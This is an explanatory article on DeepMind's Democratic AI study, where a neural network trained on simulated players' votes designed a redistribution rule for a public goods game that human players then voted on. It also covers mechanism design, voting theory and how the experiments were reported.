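# Machine-designed policies put to a human vote: Democratic AI and related methods of social choice

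## Mechanism design, voting and value alignment

In some research methods, a machine-learning system searches a very large space of possible rules, policies or written statements, and people vote on what it finds. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a neural network to redistribute money in an online game in ways that would win the players' votes, and they named the method Democratic AI. The Habermas Machine divides the work similarly, with a model drafting group statements and people ranking them.

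A machine searches for policies because there are far too many ways to share out a fund for experimenters to test each one on volunteers. The vote is the measure of success, and in Democratic AI it replaced the researchers' own idea of a fair outcome. The theory behind combining machine search with a vote comes from two older fields. Mechanism design studies how to choose rules so that people who respond to them produce a desired result. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. Both are relevant to value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, including when people's values conflict.

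### Rules and the people who respond to them

A mechanism, such as a tax schedule, an auction or a way of sharing a fund, is a rule that turns people's actions or reports into an outcome. Economists call whoever sets the rule the social planner, which can be a person, an institution or a program. The planner's basic difficulty is that people's preferences are private, so it has to ask about them, and people may have good reason to lie.

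*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of machine-learning work in this area, illustrates the point with two buyers who each submit one sealed bid. Both have a reason to exaggerate if the higher bidder wins at a price fixed in advance, and a reason to bid low if the winner pays her own bid. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid, so neither has a reason to lie.

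To see why, suppose a painting is worth £60 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is £50, she can bid £60 and win the painting for £50, a gain of £10. Any other winning bid would cost her the same £50, and a bid below £50 would lose. If the best rival bid is £70, a bid of £60 loses, but to win she would have to pay £70, more than the painting is worth to her. Her bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays, so she does best to bid £60 whatever the others do. Economists call a mechanism with this property dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or truthful.

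### From proofs to search

The second-price auction gives the item to the person who values it most. In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson worked out how a seller of a single item can instead maximize revenue. The problem is still mostly open for several items, and Liu, Liu and Wang (2026) report in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* that no comparable unified theory exists. Even with a single buyer, the best scheme may have to bundle items or sell lottery tickets for them, and the seller's maximum revenue can fall when the buyer values the items more.

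Exact formulas for revenue-maximizing mechanisms with several buyers and several items are very rare. Mertzanidis and Terzoglou (2025), in *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms*, knew of only one before their own, for two items that each buyer values at either a low or a high amount. They extended it to any number of such items under a weaker notion of truthfulness. Liu and colleagues then found an explicit optimal mechanism for two-value items under the stricter notion. Much further progress is unlikely, because they also proved that once the number of possible values can grow, computing the best revenue is at least as hard as counting the solutions of large combinatorial puzzles, for which nobody knows a fast method. This holds for one buyer with many items and for two items with many buyers.

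*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) uses a neural network to search for auction rules instead of deriving them mathematically. The network, RegretNet, takes in the bids and determines who gets each item and what each bidder pays. Training raises the expected revenue while pushing "regret", the most a bidder could gain by misreporting, towards zero. RegretNet recovered essentially all the known optimal auctions for several items. It also found high-revenue auctions in cases where the optimum is unknown, with up to five bidders and ten items.

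The older computational approach is to formulate the auction as a linear program, which quickly becomes unmanageably large. For two bidders and three items, with only five possible values per item, Dütting and colleagues needed 69 hours to solve the program, compared with just over nine hours for a network with lower regret.

The network's auctions are only approximately truthful, and it is hard to measure how far they fall short. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026), estimates of regret depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate and the number of random starting points. *GemNet* (2024) achieves exact truthfulness the way a second-price auction does, by letting each bidder choose from a menu of bundles and prices that does not depend on her own bid. After training, the method adjusts the prices so that no two bidders choose the same item.

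Later work on redistribution kept the central idea of treating a rule as a function with adjustable parameters and adjusting them until the results are good. Revenue is an obvious measure of a good result in an auction, but there is no agreed measure for a rule that shares money within a group.

### The public goods game

Economists study the sharing problem with the public goods game, in which players keep money or pay it into a shared fund that grows and is then divided among them. In the version that Koster and colleagues used, four players each receive an endowment of coins at the start of a round and decide how many to pay in. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6. If they then divide it equally, a player with endowment *e* who pays in *c* coins ends the round with

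*e* − *c* + 0.4 × (total paid in by all four),

because each coin becomes 1.6 coins and her quarter of that is 0.4. A coin paid in therefore costs its giver 0.6 coins while making the group 0.6 coins richer.

Suppose four players start with ten coins each. If all four pay in everything, each ends with 16. If one keeps her ten coins while the others pay in theirs, she ends with 22 and they end with 12. If nobody pays in, all stay at ten. This is the free-rider problem: each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but if everyone holds back, the group loses the whole gain. Koster and colleagues found that contributions under equal division fell over the ten rounds of a game.

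Under a different rule of division, each player gets back 1.6 times what she paid in, so paying in is always worthwhile. But a player who starts with ten coins can finish the round with 16, while one who starts with two can finish with only 3.2. People disagree about whether that is fair, and a vote on the rule has to settle the disagreement.

Koster and colleagues wanted a machine to search for a popular rule, but judged that training it on live players would take too long and cost too much. They instead combined imitation learning, in which a model learns to predict and copy recorded human behaviour, with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever raised it. Networks learned from records of earlier games to predict how much a person would contribute next. The planner network then set payouts for these simulated players,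 whose votes determined its reward. Assuming perfectly rational players would have been simpler, but real people often follow rules of thumb. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that imitation models can predict quite badly outside the conditions in which people generated the data, and searching for new rules takes the planner beyond those conditions.

### Two options, and more than two

The case for majority rule is strong when people choose between just two options. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for such choices that satisfies four conditions, which Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, call appealing. Informally, the rule must give a result for every pattern of votes (a tie counts as a result), treat all voters alike and treat both options alike. Fourth, a voter's shift towards an option must never hurt that option, and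 must make it win if the vote was tied. May's theorem takes no account of how much people care, and under majority rule a bare majority with a faint preference defeats a large minority with a great deal at stake.

With three or more options, "what most people want" stops having a single meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates:

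| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

A has the most first places, with eight, but thirteen voters put A last. C beats both A and B in two-way votes, though it beats B by only 11 to 10. The Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, and B wins it with 44 points to C's 38. Theorists have argued since the eighteenth century over whether B or C should win.

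Sometimes no option beats all the others in a majority vote. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Such a loop is called a majority cycle. Votes on how to divide money readily produce cycles. If three selfish people vote on how to split 60 coins, the split (40, 20, 0) loses to (0, 40, 20), because the second and third people both gain. That split loses to (20, 0, 40), which in turn loses to (40, 20, 0). A search that kept replacing the current rule with whatever beat it in a vote could cycle forever.

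Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond pairwise majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- It works for any rankings people might have.
- Its result is always a proper ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
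- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- How it ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. The Borda count fails the last one, since in the table B finishes ahead of C only because of where voters placed A and D. The political scientist William Riker concluded that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others answer that nobody should demand all five conditions at once, which seems the better view for anyone designing a vote. Arrow's result also covers only procedures that work from rankings alone, so one way to avoid it is to use ballots on which people grade the options.

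Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem in the 1970s. Under any rule that picks a winner from ranked ballots without using chance, either one voter dictates the winner, or only two options can ever win, or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her ranking. The theorem is about a lone voter, but the table can illustrate the effect with a bloc. B wins the Borda count, and the six voters in the bottom row rank C first and B second. If all six submit C, D, A, B instead, B drops from 44 points to 32 and C wins with 38.

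An auctioneer can set payments so that bidders do best by bidding honestly, but an ordinary ballot has no payments. With two options and majority rule, voters still have no reason to vote dishonestly, since voting for the option they like less can only help that option win. Democratic AI asked its players to choose between two rules at a time. The Habermas Machine asks people to rank several statements, so both theorems apply to it.

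### Whose values, and how to ask

Koster and colleagues describe the plurality of views in society as a key hurdle for value alignment, because it leaves unclear whose preferences an AI system should follow. If everyone agreed, engineers could in principle learn the right behaviour from any one person. When people disagree, somebody has to decide whom to ask and how to weigh the answers, and any way of doing so is a rule of social choice, even if its designers don't think of it as one. For example, averaging the ratings of a few hundred paid annotators is a social choice rule that gives no weight to anybody outside the pool.

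Democratic AI makes the voting rule explicit, which is an advantage, but someone still has to choose that rule. Koster and colleagues recruited players in the UK and the USA through crowdsourcing platforms and counted their votes by simple majority. Tacchetti and colleagues note that such a rule risks overriding minorities with legitimate views.

They also describe training on votes as "only a limited version of democracy", one that leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. In deliberation, people exchange reasons before they decide, which may change the preferences that a vote would only count, or turn up an option that nobody had put on the ballot. Methods that pair machine search with voting vary widely in how much deliberation they include. The players in Democratic AI tried each rule for ten rounds and then voted, with no stage for discussion. The Habermas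 Machine comes closer to deliberation, since its drafts start from opinions the participants wrote themselves.

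## How Democratic AI trained a redistribution rule to win votes

Koster and colleagues trained the planner network in Democratic AI on the votes of simulated players. They then put its rule, the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM), to a vote among human players.

### The game and the vote

Each group of four had a head player, who received 10 coins in every round, and three tail players, who all received the same amount: 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group. Chance decided who was the head player, and endowments stayed the same throughout a session. The most unequal setting, written (10, 2, 2, 2), has a Gini coefficient of 0.38, which the researchers compare to present-day Russia. (The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, towards 1, when one person has everything.)

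In each round the players privately decided how many whole coins to pay in, and then saw what everyone had contributed and received. The first ten rounds were a tutorial with equal division. The players then had ten rounds under "referee A" and ten under "referee B", which were two different rules of division. The researchers varied which rule came first. Nobody explained the rules to the players, so they had to judge each referee from experience. After voting, they played four more rounds under one of the two.

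A referee's chance of running the final rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, so three votes gave it a 75% chance. Because each vote added 25 percentage points to the chosen referee's chance, nobody could gain by voting for the one they liked less. The players also had money at stake, because their coins counted towards a bonus. They could earn up to £8 in total for 20 to 30 minutes. To compare two rules, the researchers added up the individual votes from all the groups.

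*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the study, reproduces the screens that players saw. The screens labelled equal division as the "original" earnings and showed the referee's payouts beside it as a change, which may have affected what players considered normal. The researchers did check whether the tutorial had influenced the result. In extra sessions, they followed the tutorial with a block in which players got back 1.6 times what they paid in. Players still preferred HCRM, but the researchers did not report the data.

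### Three reference rules

HCRM had to compete with three established ideas about fair shares:

- **Strict egalitarian** division is the equal split of the standard public goods game.
- **Libertarian** division gives each player 1.6 times her own contribution, so no money passes between players.
- **Liberal egalitarian** division pays players according to the fraction of their endowment that they contribute. A tail player who gives all four of her coins gets as much as a head player who gives all ten. The principle is that people are accountable for their choices but not for the advantages they started with.

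Suppose the endowments are (10, 4, 4, 4), the head player pays in 5 coins and the tail players pay in all they have. The contributions total 17 coins, and the fund grows to 27.2. Liberal egalitarian division uses the fraction of the endowment each player paid in. These fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which total 3.5, so the head player gets one seventh of the fund and each tail player gets two sevenths.

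| Rule | Payout to head player | Payout to each tail player | Head player ends with | Each tail player ends with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

The tail players do best under liberal egalitarian division, and they have three of the four votes. But the head player paid in 5 coins and got back 3.9, so she would have been better off keeping her money. Giving more wouldn't help her. If she paid in all ten coins, everyone's fraction would be 1, so the rule would amount to an equal split and she would get back only 8.8.

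How well the head player does depends on how much the others start with. When everyone contributes everything, she gets back 6.4 coins for her ten if the tail players started with 2 each, and 11.2 if they started with 6. If all four start with ten coins, liberal egalitarian and libertarian division are the same rule, because equal fractions are then equal amounts.

People's behaviour broadly fitted these incentives. In sessions with 756 players, Koster and colleagues found that contributions rose over the ten rounds under libertarian division. Under liberal egalitarian division with unequal endowments, the tail players quickly learned to contribute more. The head player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the others were poorer. Under equal division, her contributions did not depend on what the others had.

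The data on equal division came from the tutorial, which participants always played first, so the order of play could explain some of the difference between the rules. However, the researchers found almost the same pattern in a later experiment that varied the order.

### The space between the rules

The popular choice might lie somewhere between the three rules. Koster and colleagues therefore wrote a general formula with two adjustable parameters, *v* and *w*, each running from 0 to 1, and called the resulting space of rules the "ideological manifold". A player's payout is

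*v* × (relative part) + (1 − *v*) × (absolute part).

The absolute part counts contributions in coins. If *c* is the player's own contribution and *c*ₒ is the average contribution of the other three, it is

1.6 × [*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *c*ₒ].

The relative part counts contributions as fractions of endowments. If *f* is the player's own fraction and *f*ₒ is the average fraction of the other three, it is

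1.6 × (*C*/*P*) × [*w* × *f* + (1 − *w*) × *f*ₒ],

where *C* is the sum of all four contributions and *P* is the sum of all four fractions. Multiplying by *C*/*P* converts fractions back into coins, so that the four payouts add up to the fund.

The parameter *w* sets how much a player's own contribution matters compared with the other players', and *v* sets whether contributions count as coins or as fractions. Libertarian division has *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, while liberal egalitarian division has *w* = 1 and *v* = 1. Strict egalitarian division has *w* = 1/4, which gives each player's contribution the same weight in everyone's payout, so the fund splits equally whatever the value of *v*.

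The researchers intended to train the planner against a single opponent, so they needed to know which of these rules would be hardest to beat. They ran a round-robin tournament of simulated elections in which virtual players (the networks that imitated people) voted. They estimated vote shares from 4,096 simulated blocks of ten rounds.

Liberal egalitarian division won in the nine-rule version that Koster and colleagues give in the preprint. It took about 65% of the votes against rules that ignored a player's own contribution (*w* = 0), about 58% against rules with *w* = 1/2, and 53.3% against libertarian division. Its closest opponent was the rule halfway between liberal egalitarian and libertarian division (*w* = 1, *v* = 1/2), against which it took 50.6%. The virtual players clearly preferred payouts that followed their own contributions, but only slightly preferred counting those contributions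 as fractions.

The nine rules did not include strict egalitarian division, but it lies between the *w* = 0 and *w* = 1/2 rules, which all lost by wide margins.

Liberal egalitarian division was also the tournament's only Nash equilibrium. If both sides in an election propose it, neither can win more votes by switching to another rule in the space. There were no majority cycles. A likely reason is that every rule applies one formula to all four players. In the cycle over how to split 60 coins, each new proposal won by making a particular person lose out, but these formulas cannot single out a player by name.

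Researchers chose the planner's rivals, and this choice directly affected training because the planner learned to win elections against those particular rivals. The preprint presents this choice as a form of human control. A later method, HCMD-zero, does not use a rival chosen by researchers.

### Virtual players

The virtual players were trained on roughly 4,000 sets of data from pilot experiments. The preprint lists 4,809 blocks of ten rounds. People had played them under many rules, including earlier versions of HCRM, and with many different endowments. All four players had the same endowment in 966 blocks. The most common set of endowments was (10, 5, 4, 3), used in 1,271 blocks.

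In the published paper, Koster and colleagues write that they included "a handful of pilot games" in which someone had dropped out and been replaced by a bot that responded randomly. But according to the preprint, only 2,491 of the 4,809 blocks had all four people in them, so nearly half had at least one dropout. The researchers excluded the bots' moves from the modelling, but many of the people whom the networks learned to imitate had been playing alongside a bot.

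Each virtual player is a small neural network that predicts one person's next contribution. After every round, it receives each of the four players' endowment, contribution, contribution as a fraction of endowment, and payout, for a total of 16 numbers. The network includes a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information between rounds, so its prediction can depend on the whole game so far. For example, it can learn that people tend to give less after several rounds of poor returns.

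The network outputs a probability for each possible contribution from 0 to 10 coins, excluding any above the player's endowment. During training, the researchers adjusted the network to give higher probability to the contributions that people had made. Training took 30,000 updates and less than six hours on ordinary processors. In a game, a virtual player draws its contribution at random from these probabilities, so its choices vary somewhat, as a real person's do.

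The researchers tuned the network's design on data from 384 people who were not in the training records. Some of these people had played with endowments of (10, 6, 6, 6) or (10, 8, 8, 8), which were not among the training conditions, so the check tested whether the networks could handle somewhat unfamiliar games. In the preprint's charts, the virtual players' contributions under each rule look much like people's.

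To see whether the human data were necessary, the researchers trained a second planner on simulated "rational players" built without any. Each of these players starts with a random level of generosity. After every round, it adjusts its contributions in the direction that would have raised its own earnings, assuming the other players' contributions stay the same. The simulated players are given the exact redistribution rule, which real players had to work out. Real players preferred HCRM to the rule that the second planner produced.

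### Predicting a vote

The virtual players needed some way to vote. In pilot sessions, the best predictor of a person's vote was her relative payout, meaning what she received from the fund divided by her endowment. Koster and colleagues added this up over ten rounds for each rule. If the totals are *R*(A) and *R*(B), the probability that a virtual player votes for rule A is

1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × [*R*(A) − *R*(B)])).

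This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. The probability is 50% if the totals are equal, 80% with a difference of 1 in favour of A, and 94% with a difference of 2. The slope, 1.4, sets how sharply votes respond to money. The researchers got similar redistribution rules with a wide range of other slopes.

Dividing by the endowment makes poorer players more sensitive to each coin. To gain one point over ten rounds, a head player needs one extra coin per round, while a tail player with an endowment of 4 needs 0.4.

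In the example with endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), suppose contributions stay at 5, 4, 4 and 4 for all ten rounds. Each tail player's total is 19.4 under liberal egalitarian division and 17 under strict egalitarian division, so she votes for the liberal egalitarian rule with a probability of 97%. The head player's totals are 3.9 and 6.8, so she votes for it with a probability of 2%. On average, the liberal egalitarian rule gets about 2.9 of the 4 votes.

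However, the head player loses money by contributing under this rule, and she may well stop. The fund would then contain only the tail players' 12 coins, which would grow to 19.2, and each of them would get 6.4. This is less than the 6.8 they would get from strict egalitarian division if the head player still paid in 5. Each tail player's probability of voting for liberal egalitarian division would fall to 20%, and the rule's expected votes would fall from 2.9 to about 0.6.

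A harsher rule that gives the head player nothing would look even better to the tail players at first. With contributions of 5, 4, 4 and 4, each tail player would get 9.1 coins. But once the head player stopped contributing, each would get only 6.4, the same as under libertarian division. Three tail players can outvote one head player, but they cannot make her contribute, so a rule that simply takes from the richest would soon have none of her coins to redistribute. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the task as finding a compromise between overtaxing the rich, which lowers the group's output, and an unfettered market, which benefits only a minority.

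The vote model counts payouts from the fund but not the coins that players keep, so a head player who keeps all ten coins and receives no payout scores zero. The model may therefore underestimate how much people like a rule under which they keep their money.

Koster and colleagues also analysed how well relative payout predicted real votes in the later experiments, in which HCRM faced four rivals. It was the only factor they tested with a statistically significant effect against every rival. They call it the strongest predictor in all four cases, but in their table, the absolute number of coins a player received had a larger test statistic against libertarian and liberal egalitarian division. Against those two rivals, players also leaned towards HCRM for reasons that none of the tested factors explained. The group's total contributions had no significant effect in any comparison. Relative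 payout seems to be a reasonable basis for simulated votes, but people apparently cared about the absolute number of coins too.

### Training the planner

In each round the planner receives 12 numbers: each of the four players' endowment, contribution, and contribution as a fraction of endowment. It outputs four positive shares that add up to 1, so it can divide the fund in any proportion but cannot add money or hold any back.

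Koster and colleagues used a graph network, a design that represents each player as a point and connects every pair of points. The network applies the same calculations at every point and along every connection, so a player's number does not affect their payout. It therefore could not learn a rule such as "never pay player 2".

The researchers also deliberately gave the planner no memory of earlier rounds, so it cannot punish a player for having held back before. This probably makes the planner somewhat less effective, but it makes the learned rule much easier to understand. Anyone can map the whole rule by trying different contributions and recording the payouts, and with three similar tail players the result fits on a two-dimensional chart. The researchers mention privacy as another advantage, because the planner cannot track an individual's history.

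Training consisted of 10,000 updates. For each one, the computer simulated 512 ten-round games under the planner and 512 under liberal egalitarian division. It paired each game under the planner with one under liberal egalitarian division, and the four virtual players in each pair voted. This gave 2,048 votes per update, or about 20 million over the whole of training. The tail players had 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 10 coins, a wider range than real players would face, which helped to prevent the planner from fitting a few settings too closely.

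The planner's objective, *J*, is the expected number of votes it wins out of four. Each update needs the gradient of *J*, which shows how a small change to each of the network's internal parameters would change the expected votes. The parameters affect the votes in two ways:

- They change how the planner divides a given fund. This effect is smooth, and standard calculus gives its size.
- They change what players contribute in later rounds, because virtual players respond to their payouts. Contributions are whole coins drawn at random, so there is no smooth curve to differentiate.

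The researchers dealt with the jump between whole coins by using a policy gradient method, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. Instead of differentiating the contributions themselves, it differentiates their probabilities. If certain contributions occurred in games that won many votes, the update changes the payouts in ways that make those contributions more likely. If they occurred in games that won few votes, it makes them less likely. The formula that combines both effects is

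*S* = *J* + [*J*] × (sum of log *p*(*c*) over all four players and rounds 2 to 10),

where *p*(*c*) is the probability that a virtual player gave to the contribution it actually made. The square brackets mean that the calculation treats *J* as a fixed number there, and it treats the contributions *c* as fixed too. The first round is missing because players make their first contribution before they have seen any payouts, so the planner cannot influence it. The researchers also subtracted the average result of each batch from *J*, so that what counted was whether a game had gone better or worse than usual. This makes the estimate of the gradient less noisy.

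Without the term for later contributions, the planner would tend towards the trap in the worked example, because moving money from the head player to the tail players wins votes when contributions are held fixed. The extra term accounts for how the head player responds and for the resulting smaller fund in the following rounds.

After 10,000 updates, the researchers froze the network. The resulting rule, HCRM, is a variant of liberal egalitarian division that penalizes low contributions more heavily. In the preprint's simulations, HCRM was only slightly more popular than liberal egalitarian division, the rule it had trained against, winning 51% to 52% of virtual votes depending on the endowments. It won 52% to 61% against libertarian division and 61% to 68% against strict egalitarian division.

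### Back to real players

A rule may win the votes of virtual players by exploiting flaws in how they imitate people, and the researchers did not correct those flaws with real responses during training. The method therefore ends with an election among new people. The researchers used lists of earlier participants to exclude them, but could not be completely certain that everyone was new because they collected no personal identifiers. The trained rule, HCRM, won a majority of the votes against each of the three reference rules.

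The researchers could also add the new games to the records, train better virtual players, and then train a new planner on those players. They went through this cycle more than once, and an earlier version of HCRM had already competed in the sessions that supplied the contribution data for the reference rules.

Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, explain why the repetition is necessary. Designing a good rule requires accurate models of how people respond to it, but nobody can record those responses until the rule exists. The first virtual players can only imitate people who lived under other, possibly worse, rules. Each cycle narrows that gap by recording people under a rule closer to the final one. They also note that imitation does not capture cases in which a whole group shifts from one stable pattern of behaviour to another, as when enough people own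 telephones that everyone else wants one.

They also raise the possibility that people could try to manipulate the training. The vote at the end of a session gives a player no reason to misreport which referee she prefers. But if she knew that researchers would use her choices to design a future rule, she could play or vote differently to push that rule in her favour, and the method does not guarantee protection against this. A player in a small paid game among strangers has little to gain from doing so, but people who expected to live under the rule would have a much stronger incentive.

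## How people voted on the rule that Democratic AI found

The first three experiments in the Democratic AI study had 4,776 participants in total. Experiment 1 measured how much players contributed under the three reference rules. In experiments 2 and 3, players chose between HCRM and a rival rule. A fourth experiment, with 244 more players, compared HCRM with human referees who divided the fund.

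### Contributions under the reference rules

Experiment 1 had 756 players, and the tail players had 2, 4 or 10 coins each. People seem to have started from rules of thumb, since across the study most head players contributed none, half or all of their coins in the first round.

Koster and colleagues found that contributions later fell under strict egalitarian division and rose under libertarian division, but both changes were small, though statistically clear. The round number accounted for about 2% to 6% of the variation in head players' contributions under strict egalitarian division and about 1% to 7% under libertarian division. Contributions varied far more between players than over the ten rounds.

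Under liberal egalitarian division, the tail players' endowment accounted for 7% of the variation in the head player's contributions. There was also some sign that the head player gave less to poorer groups under libertarian division, where the others' wealth doesn't affect her payout. Koster and colleagues reported that effect as significant in the preprint, but it was not significant in the published analysis (P = 0.069).

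### What HCRM pays for

HCRM broadly follows liberal egalitarian division, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of what they have.

If the endowments are (10, 4, 4, 4), the tail players contribute everything and the head player contributes 3 coins, the fund grows from 15 coins to 24. Liberal egalitarian division would return 2.2 coins to the head player and 7.3 to each tail player. If HCRM gave the head player nothing, each tail player would get 8. The whole fund always goes back to the group, so any coins withheld from one player go to the other three. Koster and colleagues note that this gives head and tail players a strong incentive to compete to contribute more.

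The researchers defined a group's surplus as the coins its members ended up with divided by the coins they had received as endowments. The surplus is 1 if nobody contributes and 1.6 if everyone contributes everything. They judged that HCRM struck a favourable balance between a high surplus and a low Gini coefficient, although it had been trained only to win votes. They also concluded that people in this kind of game prefer rules that penalize free riders.

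Games in which everyone starts with 10 coins test that conclusion well, because libertarian and liberal egalitarian division are then the same rule, and HCRM can differ from it only in how it treats low and high contributions. In two separate samples of players, HCRM won 60% and 65% of the votes against that rule. These results support the idea that players liked the penalty itself, or the bonus it paid to everyone else.

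### How the vote worked

Players knew before they met either referee that they would vote between the two. They had up to four minutes on the voting screen, which identified each referee by a letter, a colour and a symbol, and there was no discussion stage. They did not know that a neural network had designed one of the rules, so their votes measure how much they liked playing under each rule rather than their opinion of AI.

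A referee's chance of running the last four rounds equalled its share of the vote, which is the same as picking one of the four ballots at random and following it. Every vote therefore affected the odds, whereas under majority rule a fourth vote changes nothing if the other three agree.

A referee that three of the four players rejected still had a 25% chance of returning, so the election wasn't strict majority rule, although Koster and colleagues call it majoritarian. The published results are also totals of individual votes, and a rule can win most votes while losing in most groups. For example, a rule that won 4–0 in two groups and lost 1–3 in three others would have 11 of the 20 votes but a majority in only two of the five groups.

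The four members of a group had played the same games together, so their votes were not independent. To allow for this, the researchers compared each result with 10,000 random reshufflings that kept each group's votes together. They used one-tailed tests, which means they looked only for evidence that HCRM had won.

### Votes against the reference rules

In Experiment 2, HCRM won 513 of 776 votes (66%) against strict egalitarian division, 450 of 740 (61%) against libertarian division and 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) against liberal egalitarian division. All three results were statistically significant at P < 0.001. The researchers recruited more people for the last comparison because they expected, based on simulations, that it would be the closest. They set the target sample sizes in advance and did not stop early.

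Koster and colleagues also broke down the votes by endowment. HCRM's share was:

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% |

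HCRM won a majority of votes against strict egalitarian and libertarian division in every setting. Against liberal egalitarian division, the published paper reports that HCRM won 47.4% of votes under "the most unequal conditions", which was not reliably different from an even split. That figure combines the two settings where tail players had 2 or 4 coins. In the most unequal setting alone, HCRM won only 162 of 372 votes (43.5%). That share would be reliably below half in a simple test that treated votes as independent, but votes in the same group were linked, and the paper tests the two settings only together.

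Much of HCRM's overall lead over liberal egalitarian division came from groups with no inequality. In the four unequal settings combined, HCRM won 711 of 1,396 votes, or 51%. Its share was higher when inequality was moderate and lower when inequality was high. There is therefore only weak evidence that people preferred HCRM to the best existing rule for compensating the less well off, though HCRM was clearly more popular than the other two rules.

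The simulated votes correctly predicted that liberal egalitarian division would be the hardest rival to beat, but not how much inequality would affect the result. HCRM's share of the virtual players' votes against liberal egalitarian division barely changed with the endowments, while its share of real players' votes ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%. However, in explaining the design of the fourth experiment, the researchers wrote that their simulations had shown liberal egalitarian division to be optimal at (10, 2, 2, 2).

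### How many people voted

The published paper gives the number of participants in Experiment 2 as 2,508, but the vote totals above add up to 3,260. The preprint's table of votes accounts for most of the difference. It lists 776 votes in the comparison with strict egalitarian division, 740 in the libertarian comparison and 1,768 in the liberal egalitarian one. The last two add up to 2,508, so the stated number almost certainly leaves out the 776 people in the first comparison. Including them gives 3,284, and adding the 756 people in Experiment 1 and the 736 in Experiment 3 gives 4,776, the paper's overall total.

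A smaller discrepancy remains in the vote counts. The published text counts 1,744 votes in the liberal egalitarian comparison, but the preprint's table has 1,768. The published charts show 716 votes in the libertarian comparison, but the text and the table both have 740. HCRM's own votes are the same in each version and the gaps are all multiples of four, so whole groups seem to be missing from the lower counts. HCRM comes out ahead either way. If those groups did vote, they must have voted unanimously for the rival, and HCRM's share against liberal egalitarian division was 53.8%. If their votes were never recorded, its share was 54.5%.

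The journal issued a correction in September 2022 (*Publisher Correction*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), but the version in its October issue still gives 2,508.

### Richer and poorer voters

Tail players cast three of every four votes, so a rule could win by pleasing them alone. The charts give separate counts for head and tail players. In the four unequal settings combined, HCRM received:

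| Rival rule | Tail players' votes | Head players' votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 329 of 459 (72%) | 68 of 153 (44%) |
| Libertarian | 339 of 441 (77%) | 32 of 147 (22%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 519 of 1,029 (50%) | 192 of 343 (56%) |

When players chose between HCRM and libertarian division, their votes split sharply by wealth, with tail players wanting HCRM and head players wanting to keep the proceeds of their own contributions. The split was smaller when the choice was between HCRM and strict egalitarian division, and when the tail players had 8 coins each, most head players also chose HCRM.

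When the alternative was liberal egalitarian division at (10, 2, 2, 2), 54 of 88 head players preferred HCRM, but only 108 of 264 tail players did. These tail players were the poorest in the study. They may have voted this way because the planner had learned to keep the head player contributing, and this cost them more than they thought it was worth.

After voting, players also answered seven questions about the referees. By far the best predictor of a person's vote was which referee she thought would make her do better individually. Her views on which was fairer, more transparent, better for the majority, better for everyone or better at encouraging collaboration also predicted it, but much less strongly. Koster and colleagues concluded that voting was mostly, though not exclusively, self-interested.

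These answers call for some caution, because people who have just made a choice may give reasons that justify it. Players rated HCRM as more "transparent or predictable" than strict egalitarian division, even though an equal split is about as predictable as a rule can be. The researchers themselves call this perhaps incongruous. Some players may have rated the referee they preferred higher on everything.

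### The rule trained on rational players

Experiment 3 tested whether the planner needed training data from real people. Its 736 participants compared HCRM with the rule from the second planner, which had trained on simulated rational players. HCRM won 421 votes, or 57.2%.

With unequal endowments, the second planner had learned to pay mainly the tail players and neglect the head player. Real head players quickly stopped contributing, which left less money for everyone, and the groups' surplus was clearly lower than under HCRM. The strategy presumably worked better in training because the simulated head players changed their contributions gradually, while real people could stop as soon as they felt cheated.

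The second planner still used some human data. To avoid putting its rational players at an undue disadvantage, Koster and colleagues gave them the same voting formula as the virtual players, which was derived from real people's votes. The experiment therefore tests the value of imitating how people contribute, but not the value of knowing how they vote.

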